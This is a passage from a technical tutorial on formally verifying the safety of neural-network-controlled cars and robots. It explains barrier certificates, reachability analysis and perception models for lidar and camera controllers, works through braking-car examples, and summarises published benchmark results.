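
1. B ≤ 0 in every state of the initial set I.
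2. B > 0 in every state of the unsafe set U.
3. In every state where B = 0, B is decreasing along the motion.

To check the third condition, we multiply the slope of B in each state variable by that variable's rate of change and add up the products. The rates of change come from the equations of motion, with the network's output inserted as the control input, so we don't need to solve the equations.

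To see why the conditions imply safety, suppose a trajectory starts in I and later enters U. Then B is at most 0 at the start and positive on entry. Since B changes continuously, it must equal 0 at some last moment before entry and stay positive from then until entry. B cannot be decreasing at that moment, but the third condition requires it to be, so no such trajectory exists. The argument assumes no time limit, so it covers any length of operation.

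The braking car doesn't meet the third condition in this form, because its B stays constant instead of decreasing. Replacing "decreasing" with "not increasing" would make the condition too weak. For example, if a variable x starts at −1 and grows at a constant rate of 1 per second, it reaches the unsafe set U of all x ≥ 1 after 2 s. Yet the function B = x³ is negative at the start and positive on U, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero where B = 0. A second valid version requires that B not increase in any state, not only where B = 0, so B can never rise above its starting value. The braking car satisfies this version.

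### Where the unsafe set enters

Only the second condition involves U. Without it, B = −1 would satisfy the remaining conditions for any system, because it is negative on I and has no zero level to check.

If the designers change U but keep the plant and controller, they can therefore start by rechecking the second condition. The old certificate is still valid if U has shrunk, but it may fail if U has grown. The easiest repair is then to add a constant to B. For example, if the wall turns out to be 2 m closer, B + 2 is a certificate for the new wall, with the same rate of change as B. But it certifies fewer starting states, so the first condition must be rechecked too. For instance, a car that started with B = −1 is no longer covered. If no constant works, the designers need a new function and have to prove all three conditions again.

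Changing the controller or plant affects only the third condition. If the obstacle moves, B must also depend on time, and its rate of change then includes a term for the boundary's movement.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate proves safety for one fixed controller, such as full braking or a particular neural network. A control barrier function shows that in every certified state, some available input keeps the machine safe. Researchers usually write it with the opposite sign, h = −B, so that the certified states are those with h ≥ 0. For the car, h = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking.

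The definition in Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a widely used verifier, applies to plants whose rates of change are linear in the control input. In every state with h ≥ 0, some permitted input must achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. As h approaches 0 it has to fall more and more slowly, and at 0 it may not fall at all. A machine that always chooses such an input never reaches a negative h.

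If the car brakes at a rate u, dh/dt = −v × (1 − u/a). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the condition lets the car coast at 20 m from the wall. The car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 m, at 4 m/s² or more at 12 m, and with full force at 10 m. A larger α lets the car brake later and harder.

This does not prove that a learned controller is safe, because its output may violate the condition. One remedy is to substitute the network's output for the input and verify that the inequality holds in every state with h ≥ 0. This gives a slightly stronger form of an ordinary barrier certificate. The other is to correct the network's output at run time with a safety filter, described in a later section.

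### The largest set one can certify

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the inevitable collision set directly. Let m(x) be the distance of state x from U, counted as negative inside U. The value function J(x) is the smallest value of m over the entire future if the machine is controlled as well as possible:

J(x) = maximum over all control strategies of the minimum over all times t ≥ 0 of m(x(t)).

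If J(x) is negative, every strategy leads into U, so x is in the inevitable collision set. If J(x) is zero or positive, some strategy avoids U. For the car, m is d and the best strategy is full braking, so J = d − v²/(2a), which is the same function as h. At 9 m and 10 m/s, J equals −1 because the car would need one more metre to stop, even under full braking.

Few systems have such a formula, so engineers compute J numerically. In discrete time, the computation starts with J = m and repeats the update

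new J(x) = the smaller of m(x) and the largest J(next state) that any input can achieve.

Each repetition extends the calculation one step further ahead, and the computation ends when the values stop changing. In continuous time, the update becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type. The method assumes that any disturbance takes its worst value at each step. If the network's actual output replaces the best input, the sign of the result marks the backward reachable set of that network. The rover test in the first section used the method this way.

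The usual method stores J on a grid. With 100 grid points per state variable, each additional variable multiplies the memory and the work by 100. The braking car needs 10,000 values, and the four-variable robot needs 100 million, or about 0.8 GB. Six variables need a trillion values, or 8 TB, and the competition's twelve-variable quadrotor would need 10²⁴. Even with 20 points per variable, the quadrotor would need about 4 × 10¹⁵ values. The grid also leaves errors between its points, so the sign of J counts as a proof only if the engineer bounds them.

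Barrier functions can avoid the grid. Any function that meets the three conditions is a valid certificate, even if it does not approximate J, and a simple one may be enough to separate I from U.

### Learning a certificate

For the car, B follows from the stopping distance. For a robot that steers around an obstacle under the control of a neural network, nobody can simply write B down. An older method is sum-of-squares programming, which searches for polynomials that are provably non-negative because they are sums of squares. According to Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, it generally requires polynomial dynamics and a careful choice of the terms in B. Many researchers now learn B from data in a loop:

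1. Fit a candidate to sampled states or simulated trajectories.
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a state that breaks one of the conditions.
3. If it finds one, add this counterexample to the data and fit again.
4. If it proves that none exists, the candidate is a certificate.

Before the fourth step, the candidate proves nothing, however well it fits the data. Suppose training on the fully braking car produces the candidate B = v − d. It is positive on U, and under full braking it changes at the rate v − 5, which is negative at all speeds below 5 m/s. If the training data contain only such speeds, the candidate fits the data perfectly. But B is 0 for a car that is 12 m from the wall at 12 m/s. This car needs 14.4 m to stop and hits the wall at 4.9 m/s.

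The solver might instead return a state in which the car is 8 m away and moving at 8 m/s. This state also breaks the third condition, but the car stops after 6.4 m. A counterexample shows only that the candidate certificate is wrong, and the system may still be safe.

Tuncali and colleagues gave an early example with a neural network in the loop. The network steers a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight path. The state consists of the distance e from the path and the angle θ between the car's heading and the path. The car starts with e between −1 and 1 and θ within 11.25 degrees of zero. A state is unsafe if the distance exceeds 5 or the angle reaches almost 90 degrees.

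The researchers looked for a certificate of the form B = W − ℓ, where W is a quadratic function of e and θ and ℓ is a constant. The zero level of B is then an ellipse. Fitting W is easy because its value at a known state is linear in its unknown coefficients. For example, p₁e² + p₂eθ + p₃θ² at e = 2 and θ = 0.1 is 4p₁ + 0.2p₂ + 0.01p₃. Requiring W to be positive and to decrease along the simulated trajectories therefore gives a list of linear inequalities, which a linear program solves.

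A solver called dReal, which can handle functions such as sine and tanh, then searched the region between the initial and unsafe sets for a state in which W fails to decrease. When it found one, the tool ran a new simulation from that state to add more inequalities. Once dReal found no such state, the tool chose ℓ so that the ellipse contained I and missed U, and dReal checked both requirements.

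The method succeeded for networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons, taking one to three rounds on average. The average total time was 55 s for 10 neurons and 153 s for 1,000, but 746 s for 300, because the solver's search heuristics sometimes work badly. The proofs hold for unlimited time, but they cover only a simple car model with two state variables, and Tuncali and colleagues cautioned that they had not yet tried the method on real designs.

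Zhao and colleagues trained the controller (5 hidden neurons) and the certificate (10) together on almost the same problem. They used points on a 256 by 256 grid of states as training data, without any simulation, and the loss function penalised every point at which the pair broke one of the three conditions. A solver then checked the result. Controllers trained this way usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly otherwise, for example by failing to settle on the path, so the researchers added terms to the loss that reward stability.

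### Faster checks

Solvers such as dReal become slow when the certificate is itself a large network. The tutorial by Li and colleagues replaces them with α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The user chooses a box that contains all certified states and asks the tool to show that, for every state x in the box,

h(x) < 0, or the best available dh/dt is at least −α × h(x).

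Since dh/dt is linear in the input, the best input is at a corner of the permitted range. The robot has two inputs, so there are four corners to test. The condition contains the slopes of h, so the tool adds the calculation of those slopes to the network's calculation and bounds both together. It can check tens of thousands of pieces of the box at once, and a piece passes if one of the two alternatives holds throughout it.

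This condition shows only that the machine can stay within the set h ≥ 0. The formula used by Vertovec and colleagues also requires h < 0 throughout U. A function that is negative everywhere would still meet both requirements, because the set h ≥ 0 would be empty. A safety proof therefore also has to show that h ≥ 0 on the whole initial set.

Vertovec and colleagues took a similar approach using simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes, and compared it with dReal on the same trained certificates. Each row of the table is one benchmark system.

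| Hidden layers of the certificate | Regions examined | Linear bounds (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.7 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.8 | – |

On a desktop computer with a single graphics card, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster where both methods finished. Running time depends only partly on the certificate's size. The four certificates with two layers of 64 neurons took from under 2 s to 36 minutes. Most splitting occurred where h or the margin of the derivative condition was close to zero.

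A certificate that uses ReLUs is piecewise linear, so a verifier can list the pieces and check each one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) found that listing the pieces took far longer than checking them. Every certificate that met the condition on the motion also met the conditions on I and U, which suggests that the condition on the motion is the hardest to meet.

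### Building the check into the training

The loop can fail repeatedly if training produces functions that are hard to bound. Li and colleagues recommend including the verifier's bounds in the loss function, so that training improves the guaranteed worst case over each piece of the state space. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

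*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) eliminates the separate check. Its loss function uses enclosures of B over all of I and all of U, and enclosures of B's rate of change over small sets that cover the zero level. That level moves with every training step, so the method has to enclose it again each time. If the loss reaches zero, training has proved that all three conditions hold everywhere.

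They tested the new method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random starting networks for each. Every run succeeded, with average times between 0.5 and 19 s. On a system with eight variables, the new method took 1.0 s on average, while FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, took 47.7 s and failed in two of ten runs. But FOSSIL was faster on 4 of the 13 systems, including one with two variables where it took 0.1 s and the new method took 19 s.

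Systems with more variables were not always harder. The eight-variable system took less time than a six-variable one from the same family. A certificate with no nonlinear layer was enough for a linear system with four variables, but it never worked on the two-variable system that took 19 s. None of these systems contains a neural network controller, so the results do not show how well the method would work on one that does.

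Far larger systems can be certified if they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports certificates for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method requires a monotone system, in which raising any state variable now never lowers any of them later. It also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state with larger values is unsafe too. For such systems, a finite number of checks at the boundary can replace a search of the whole state space.

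The braking car qualifies if we measure closeness to the wall instead of distance from it, since a closer and faster car is never safer. The robot's square obstacle does not qualify, because a robot at x = 1.5 may be inside it, while one at x = 2.5 is past it and safe.

### Objections to certificates

A barrier certificate can fail to prove that a safe system is safe. For the car, B = v²/8 − d assumes braking at 4 m/s², so at 10 m/s it certifies only distances of at least 12.5 m, although 10 m would be enough. If the initial set includes a car travelling at that speed with d = 11 m, the first condition fails and this B gives no proof. A more flexible function can certify more safe states, up to the limit set by the value function J. Vertovec and colleagues used tanh networks because these consistently gave the largest certified sets. Stefan Ratschan proved in 2018 that, for a certain class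 of safety properties, every system that satisfies the property robustly has a barrier certificate. However, nobody knows in advance how complicated that certificate will be.

That makes the search the weak point. The procedure of Tuncali and colleagues ends without a verdict if its linear program has no solution or it reaches its maximum number of rounds. The engineer then cannot tell whether the system is unsafe, the quadratic form is too simple, or the search missed a valid B. In the architecture comparison by Kranzlmüller and colleagues, some combinations of network and settings succeeded in only two of ten runs. But the search does not have to be trusted, because anyone can check the three conditions afterwards, however B was found. A faulty training run therefore cannot produce a false proof.

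Dependence on the plant model is harder to address. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the certificate for 5 m/s² no longer proves safety. It counts a car 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s as safe, but that car would hit the wall at 4 m/s. An engineer can require the third condition to hold for every braking strength the road might allow. For the car, this again leads to B = v²/8 − d, which requires 25 percent more distance. Reachability proofs depend on the model in the same way, but a claim about all time relies on the model for longer, and the model becomes less accurate as the brakes wear.

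The model also includes the timing of the controller. In the proofs by Tuncali and colleagues, the network reacts continuously. If it acts only every 0.2 s, a car at 10 m/s can travel 2 m before it starts to brake, so it needs 12 m to stop instead of 10 m. Continuous feedback changed the verdict for the competition's pendulum. An engineer can adapt the third condition to a controller that acts at intervals by requiring that, whenever B ≤ 0 at one decision, the machine stay out of U until the next decision, when B must again be at most 0. Checking this requires reachability analysis to enclose the motion, but only over one control period.

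## What if the controller sees the obstacles only through a camera or lidar?

Nearly all the proofs so far assume that the network receives the true state. A car with a camera receives pixels instead, and a robot with a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, receives one number per beam. The unsafe set U is still a condition on positions, so the proof needs a perception model that links positions to readings. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write this model as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ stands for everything else that affects the reading, such as light and weather. The control input is then

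u = network(h(s, ξ)), with ξ anywhere in a set Ξ.

A safety proof must hold for every ξ in Ξ at every step. If h(s, ξ) = s, the network receives the true state and the methods from earlier sections apply unchanged.

### The map enters twice

The positions of the obstacles now determine both U and the readings. Suppose the robot is at (3, 1.5) and one lidar beam points left. The square obstacle ends at x = 2, so the beam reads 1. If the robot has a radius of 0.2, the engineer cautiously enlarges the obstacle and extends U to x = 2.2, but the beam still travels to x = 2. Using the enlarged obstacle in the sensor model as well would be an error, because the computed reading would be 0.8 and the proof would apply to a robot that detects the obstacle's edge 0.2 closer than it is.

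Moving a wall changes the lidar's readings, and therefore the network's outputs and the trajectories, so the engineer has to prove the barrier certificate's condition on the motion again. This isn't necessary when the controller receives the true state, because moving the wall then doesn't affect that condition.

### An exact model of a lidar

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) studies an early case in which the perception model is exact. A robot moves across a flat workspace and must avoid polygonal obstacles and the outer boundary. Its lidar sends out beams separated by equal angles, and each beam measures the distance to the first edge it hits. A ReLU network turns these readings into a control input.

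A beam that points down and to the left at 45 degrees can hit the same square obstacle on its right side or its top. From (3, 2.5), it hits the right side at a distance of √2 × (x − 2). From (2.5, 3), it hits the top at a distance of √2 × (y − 2). Both formulas are affine, meaning that each is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The formula changes when the robot crosses the line y = x, where the beam hits the corner (2, 2).

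Sun and colleagues therefore draw a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam, up to the next edge. These lines and the obstacle edges cut the workspace into regions. Within a region each beam always hits the same edge, so the complete lidar reading is an affine function of position. The method then continues as follows:

1. Divide the range of every other state variable, such as speed, into small intervals. A region combined with one interval per variable forms a cell.
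2. For every pair of cells, determine whether the network could move the robot from some state in one to some state in the other in a single step. Assume that it could unless a solver proves otherwise.
3. Mark every cell that contains part of an obstacle or of the boundary.
4. Mark every cell from which the robot could move into a marked cell, and repeat until nothing changes.

A robot that starts in an unmarked cell can only move to other unmarked cells, so it is safe at every later step. The result is conservative because a single dangerous state marks a whole cell.

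The second operation takes most of the computation. Each ReLU is either on or off, and for a fixed on-off pattern the network is affine, so a convex solver can quickly check whether any robot position produces both that pattern and the required movement. A Boolean solver generates the patterns to check. When a pattern is impossible, the convex solver finds a small group of conflicting constraints, which usually rules out many other patterns too.

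Dividing the workspace took only 87 s with 298 beams and 12 corners, and produced 142,487 regions. The search for possible patterns was much less predictable. In one region, a network with 32 neurons in a single layer had only 11 possible patterns out of 2³² (about 4.3 billion), and the solver found them in under 3 s. With 62 neurons, the search took 53 s for two layers and three and a half hours for three. These times are for one region each. If every region took three and a half hours, even the 137 regions of a lidar with eight beams would take about 20 days. Sun and colleagues timed the stages separately and did not report a complete safe set for any robot.

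The exactness also depends on strong assumptions. The robot's dynamics must be linear, the map must be correct, and the beams must be free of noise. The lidar must keep a fixed heading, as on a drone that flies sideways without turning. If it rotated, the distances would no longer be affine because they would depend on the cosine of a changing angle. Later studies allowed the robot to turn, added noise and replaced the lidar with a camera, but the designers must still know the surroundings in advance. The next section covers maps built during the journey.

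### A racing car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified a one-tenth-scale racing car and then drove it. The car travels down a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s and turns right at the corner. A network steers it ten times a second, using only lidar readings. The car may start anywhere in a 20 cm wide range in the middle of the hallway, and for 7 s it must not come within 0.3 m of a wall.

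A beam's reading is the distance to the wall divided by the cosine of an angle that depends on the car's heading, so a small turn can change some readings a lot. If the wall is 1 m away, a turn of one degree changes the reading of a perpendicular beam by less than a millimetre, but it can change the reading of a beam at 75 degrees from the perpendicular by 27 cm. Near the corner, a small uncertainty about the car's position can also make it unclear which of four walls a beam hits. The verification tool, Verisig, has to follow each possibility separately, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of beams.

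The lidar has 1,081 beams. The researchers trained 12 controllers that use 21 of them, and Verisig verified seven of these controllers. For a controller with 41 beams, they divided the starting range into 100 pieces, and Verisig did not finish two of the pieces within 24 hours. It verified no controller with 61 beams. The network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time, and the car's motion and the lidar model accounted for the rest.

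Each of the 12 controllers with 21 beams then drove the physical car in a hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table shows totals of the published counts.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

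With the hallway's surfaces covered, Ivanov and colleagues' verified controllers were safe in 91 percent of runs and the others in 90 percent. The lidar model was therefore fairly accurate, but having a proof made almost no difference. These counts support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. In the unchanged hallway, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs, and the training algorithm was a better predictor of safety than verification. Six controllers trained with one algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for six trained with another.

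The crashes happened because some beams bounced away off a shiny surface, so the lidar showed open space where there was a wall. When the researchers deleted five beams near the corner in simulation, the controller that had crashed ten times was safe in only 24 percent of runs. The specification placed the walls correctly, but the proof did not carry over because its perception model left out these false readings.

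Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, added the lost beams to the model of the same car. They kept the geometric formula for the distances and trained a classifier on real scans to predict which beams will disappear at each position, and so read the maximum range. They chose this over training a network to generate the distances directly because a network's output is continuous. To go from 1 m to 5 m, it would also have to produce every distance in between, which the real lidar does not report, and these extra distances would make the proof harder. They also added a network that cleans up the readings before they reach the controller, and with it they verified that the car navigates safely under the kind of noise that had accompanied the earlier crashes.

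### A generator in place of the camera

A few straight walls determine a lidar reading, but nobody can write down a formula for every image of a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore trained a network to produce the images. They studied a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s while a camera on its wing looks at the runway. The state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ, and the unsafe set is

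U = {p < −10 m or p > 10 m}.

The controller receives a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. From it, the controller estimates p and θ, then steers by −0.74 times the estimate of p minus 0.44 times the estimate of θ.

The researchers trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are p, θ and two latent variables, which account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible. They trained a second network to distinguish the generated images from the simulator's, and trained the generator to produce images that the second network would mistake for the simulator's. They then connected the generator's output to the controller's input. This gives a single network that turns four numbers into a steering angle, so the methods for controllers that receive the state apply to it.

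They divided the state space into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all its states and all values of the latent variables, and used these to find the cells that the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region around the centreline within 16 s and then stops changing, so the aircraft stays in that region permanently. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the edge of the runway in which the aircraft points outwards and probably has no time to turn.

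This proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much that leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, on a scale where turning one white pixel black counts as 1. Using these distances, they found that one generator, which they rejected, never drew large parts of the centreline dashes. But measuring the distance does not extend the proof to real images, because the controller might react differently to a real image than to the nearest generated one. All the training images also came from one 200 m stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

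Choosing the range of latent values also requires judgement. After a first round of verification, the researchers noticed that the generator drew unrealistic images when either latent variable was near −1 or 1, so they limited both to between −0.8 and 0.8. This is reasonable if no camera would produce such images, but the proof then covers only images generated from the narrower range.

### From the runway to the road

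Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, found that the cell method adds a lot of excess to the reachable set. It computes the range of steering angles and then combines it with the range of states, which discards the relation between them, as interval arithmetic did in the two-neuron example. They avoid this by composition, analysing the generator, the controller and the plant equations as one function. The cell method also rounds the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. To round less often, they unroll the loop, joining two or three steps into one larger network. On the taxiing problem, the final region had 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition and 240 with composition and two unrolled steps.

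The second case is a car that must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. Its controller estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel camera image, receives the true speed, and sets the brakes 20 times a second. A state is unsafe if the distance has reached zero while the car is still moving. The researchers divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

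Analysing one step at a time proved no cell safe, not even those where the car is almost 60 m away and barely moving. In the slowest cells, the car moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but the cells are 0.6 m long, so rounding outwards adds a whole cell to the reachable set at each step. After 99 steps, or about 5 s, the computed set reaches the obstacle. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulation found collisions in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided.

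Letting the controller act less often made the proof easier. At 10 decisions per second, the undecided share fell from 38.7 to 7.4 percent, and at five it fell to 3.5 percent, although a few more cells became unsafe. The car moves further between decisions, so the same rounding matters less. A designer could slow the controller down to obtain a proof, but it would then perform slightly worse.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues classified every cell of the original 20-decision version as safe or unsafe. They first searched for collisions by simulation, then computed reachable sets forward, splitting them where necessary, and worked backward from the unsafe set for the cells that remained. Combining forward and backward analysis had been proposed earlier that year, but not tested. The backward computation settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells after forward analysis had failed on them.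 Unrolling settled only three, and the researchers do not know why it helped so little.

| Images | Method | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, adversarially trained generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, same generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

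The GPU-hours in the first row come from unspecified hardware, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells in the last row. They expect the full colour version to take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

The world model in that row uses physical quantities as its latent variables, which fixes a weakness of the older generators. The grey braking generator, for example, has four latent variables that each range from −0.01 to 0.01, and nobody can say which weather or light those numbers represent. In the world model, the state determines the geometry of the image, and the latent variables only rescale and shift its brightness and colour values, so a range of values corresponds to a range of conditions. The proof lets these conditions change freely at every step, so it even covers light that flickers 20 times a second, which is stricter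 than necessary for most roads.

The world model is also smaller than the older generator, with 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million, and it reproduces unseen colour images more accurately. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.823 and the older generator scored 0.489. But all these images come from a driving simulator, and no theorem relates the model to a physical camera.

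For the colour result, the researchers also replaced the controller's published distance estimator, which uses attention, a type of layer that verifiers bound poorly, with a convolutional one. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with the published estimator. The proof covers the controller with the replacement, which is less accurate, with an average error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m for the published estimator.

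### Bounding the error instead of modelling the image

Many controllers estimate a few state variables from the image, then act on the estimates. For these controllers, an engineer can leave the images out of the proof and assume only that the estimates are close to the true values. Hsieh and colleagues (2022), cited by Waite and colleagues, verify vision-based systems with approximate abstractions of this kind. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "perception contract" for a condition on the estimation error under which the machine remains safe.

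The braking car from the previous section, which needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, shows how such a contract works. Suppose the controller starts to brake fully when the estimated distance falls to 10.5 m, and ignore the time between decisions. If the estimate is never more than 0.5 m too large, the car has at least 10 m left and stops in time. If the estimate can be 0.6 m too large, the car may start to brake at 9.9 m and hit the wall at 1 m/s. The contract is therefore

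estimated distance − true distance ≤ 0.5 m.

The control engineer then proves that the car is safe assuming the network meets the contract, using reachable sets or a barrier certificate with the error as a disturbance. The perception engineer has to prove that the network does meet the contract, and this part still concerns images. An average error of 0.38 m is not enough to prove it, because single errors can be much larger.

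Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives a bound on the error that holds with a chosen probability. An engineer records, say, 999 complete runs, notes the largest error in each, and sorts these 999 numbers. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. The probability that it does not exceed the 990th recorded value is therefore at least

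990 / 1,000 = 99 percent.

If that value is 0.5 m or less, the next run meets the contract, and is therefore safe, with probability at least 99 percent. The calculation needs no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

The engineer ranks whole runs because a bound that holds for 99 percent of single images is much weaker. A braking run of 11.9 s contains 238 images, and if their errors were independent, only about 9 percent of runs would stay within that bound throughout.

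The 99 percent is also an average over all the conditions in the recordings. If one run in a hundred takes place at dusk, the estimate could fail on all of those runs without contradicting the bound. The probability averages over the choice of recordings too, so for a particular set of 999 runs the true rate can be a little below 99 percent. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. A new controller can change them even on the same road, because it takes the car through different states and the camera records different images.

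### Attacks on the sensor

The set Ξ can include deliberate interference. If an attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the perception model becomes

h(s, ξ) = true reading + ξ, with every component of ξ between −ε and ε.

The proof then covers an attacker who knows the state and the network and always chooses the worst change to the measurement. The unsafe set stays the same, but the reachable sets grow. In the two-neuron example from the section on reachability, the next state is x + u and the network computes u = −x. If the attacker adds ξ to the measurement, the network computes −(x + ξ), and the next state is −ξ. With ε = 0.2, the reachable set grows from the point 0 to the interval [−0.2, 0.2]. U begins at 1.5, so the system stays safe under every attack with ε below 1.5.

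The same form describes ordinary noise. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniformly distributed noise to each of the racing car's 21 beams. An attacker does not choose values at random, so a proof against attacks uses only the range of the noise, not its distribution.

A small ε does not cover every kind of interference. When a beam is lost, its reading can jump from 1 m to 5 m, so a bound of 0.1 m per beam excludes the fault that crashed the racing car. The engineer could instead allow any five of the 21 beams to read the maximum range, but there are 20,349 ways to choose them. Letting each pixel in the braking car's grey camera image change separately adds 1,024 variables per step. Splitting the ranges of that many variables is impractical, so the verifier has to rely on bounds for the whole image at once.

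If the attacker can replace the entire image, Ξ contains every possible image, and the perception model no longer restricts what the network receives. The car must then be safe for every braking command the network can produce at its current speed. If some image makes the network release the brakes, the attacker can show that image at every step until the car hits the obstacle.

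## What if the obstacles are known only at run time?

Nearly every proof so far fixes the unsafe set U before the machine starts. A delivery robot or a car on a public road meets obstacles that are not on its map, and a proof for one map does not establish safety on another.

Training can also tie a network to one map. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, fix U in advance as a union of boxes and plan one path between them. They then compute a chain of safe sets around this path, where the car can steer from each set into the next, and train the network to follow the chain. If a box moves onto the path, the plan, the sets and the training have to be redone.

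Engineers can prove safety for a whole range of obstacle positions, prove it relative to whichever obstacle is nearest, or repeat the verification while the machine runs.

### Making the obstacle part of the state

Let (p, q) be the lower left corner of the square obstacle. The engineer adds p and q to the state, with the equations dp/dt = 0 and dq/dt = 0, and writes

U = {p ≤ x ≤ p + 1 and q ≤ y ≤ q + 1}.

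If p and q each range from 0.8 to 1.2 in the initial set, one proof covers every obstacle position in that range. The network also needs p and q as inputs. Without them, the path cannot depend on the obstacle's position and must avoid the whole area from 0.8 to 2.2 that the square might cover.

Relative coordinates sometimes make the extra variables unnecessary. The barrier certificate for the braking car contains only the distance to the wall, so it holds wherever the wall stands. With many obstacles this no longer works, and the number of variables grows quickly. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, count 63 variables for a road with five lanes and ten other road users. With 20 possible values for each variable, there are about 10⁸² situations. A verifier that works with sets does not have to check each situation separately,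 but splitting each of the 63 ranges in half still produces about 9 × 10¹⁸ pieces.

### Looking only at the nearest obstacle

Suppose a car always keeps at least its stopping distance from the nearest stationary obstacle in its path. Any others are further away, so it can stop before those too. The engineer therefore has to prove safety for only one obstacle, and the car has to measure only the distance to the nearest one.

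This argument fails if the robot can steer, because swerving away from a pillar on its left may make it hit one on its right. A proof about one pillar at a time doesn't exclude that. The ACAS Xu analysis likewise covers only one intruder. If obstacles move, the nearest may not be the most urgent. A car 15 m ahead that matches the controlled car's speed is less urgent than an oncoming car 40 m away that approaches at 30 m/s and would arrive in 1.3 s.

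The measured distance to the nearest obstacle can also drop suddenly, for example from 30 m to 8 m when someone steps into the road. A barrier certificate relies on B changing continuously, so the proof has to assume that B is at most 0 whenever a new obstacle appears.

### A filter between the network and the brakes

A safety filter is a run-time check that changes a control input which would break a safety condition. For the braking car, the filter can use the function from the section on barrier certificates, B = v²/(2a) − d, where d is now the measured distance to the nearest obstacle ahead. It enforces the control barrier condition from that section with α = 1 per second, so B may grow no faster than −B:

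dB/dt ≤ −B.

Let w be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. With maximum braking a = 5 m/s² and a speed of 10 m/s, B is 10 − d and its rate of change is 2w + 10. The condition becomes

w ≤ (d − 20) / 2.

At 30 m from the obstacle, the filter permits any acceleration up to 5 m/s². At 14 m it requires braking of at least 3 m/s², and at 10 m it requires full braking. If the network outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 30 m, the filter passes it on unchanged. At 14 m the filter replaces it with braking at 3 m/s², the closest permitted value. For a machine with several inputs, the filter must solve a small optimisation problem to find the closest permitted combination.

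The proof then covers the filter and its unsafe set, whatever the network does. Nobody has to analyse the network's weights, even if it is badly trained or engineers replace it. But the filter needs the true speed and distance, or a margin for the perception error, and the brakes must deliver 5 m/s². The proof also doesn't guarantee that the car makes progress. If the network always accelerates towards a wall, the filter will stop the car in front of the wall and keep it there.

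The limit is valid only at the moment the filter computes it. A filter that acts at intervals therefore has to check the state at the end of each interval, as the control envelope for car-following did.

### Repeating the reachability proof during the drive

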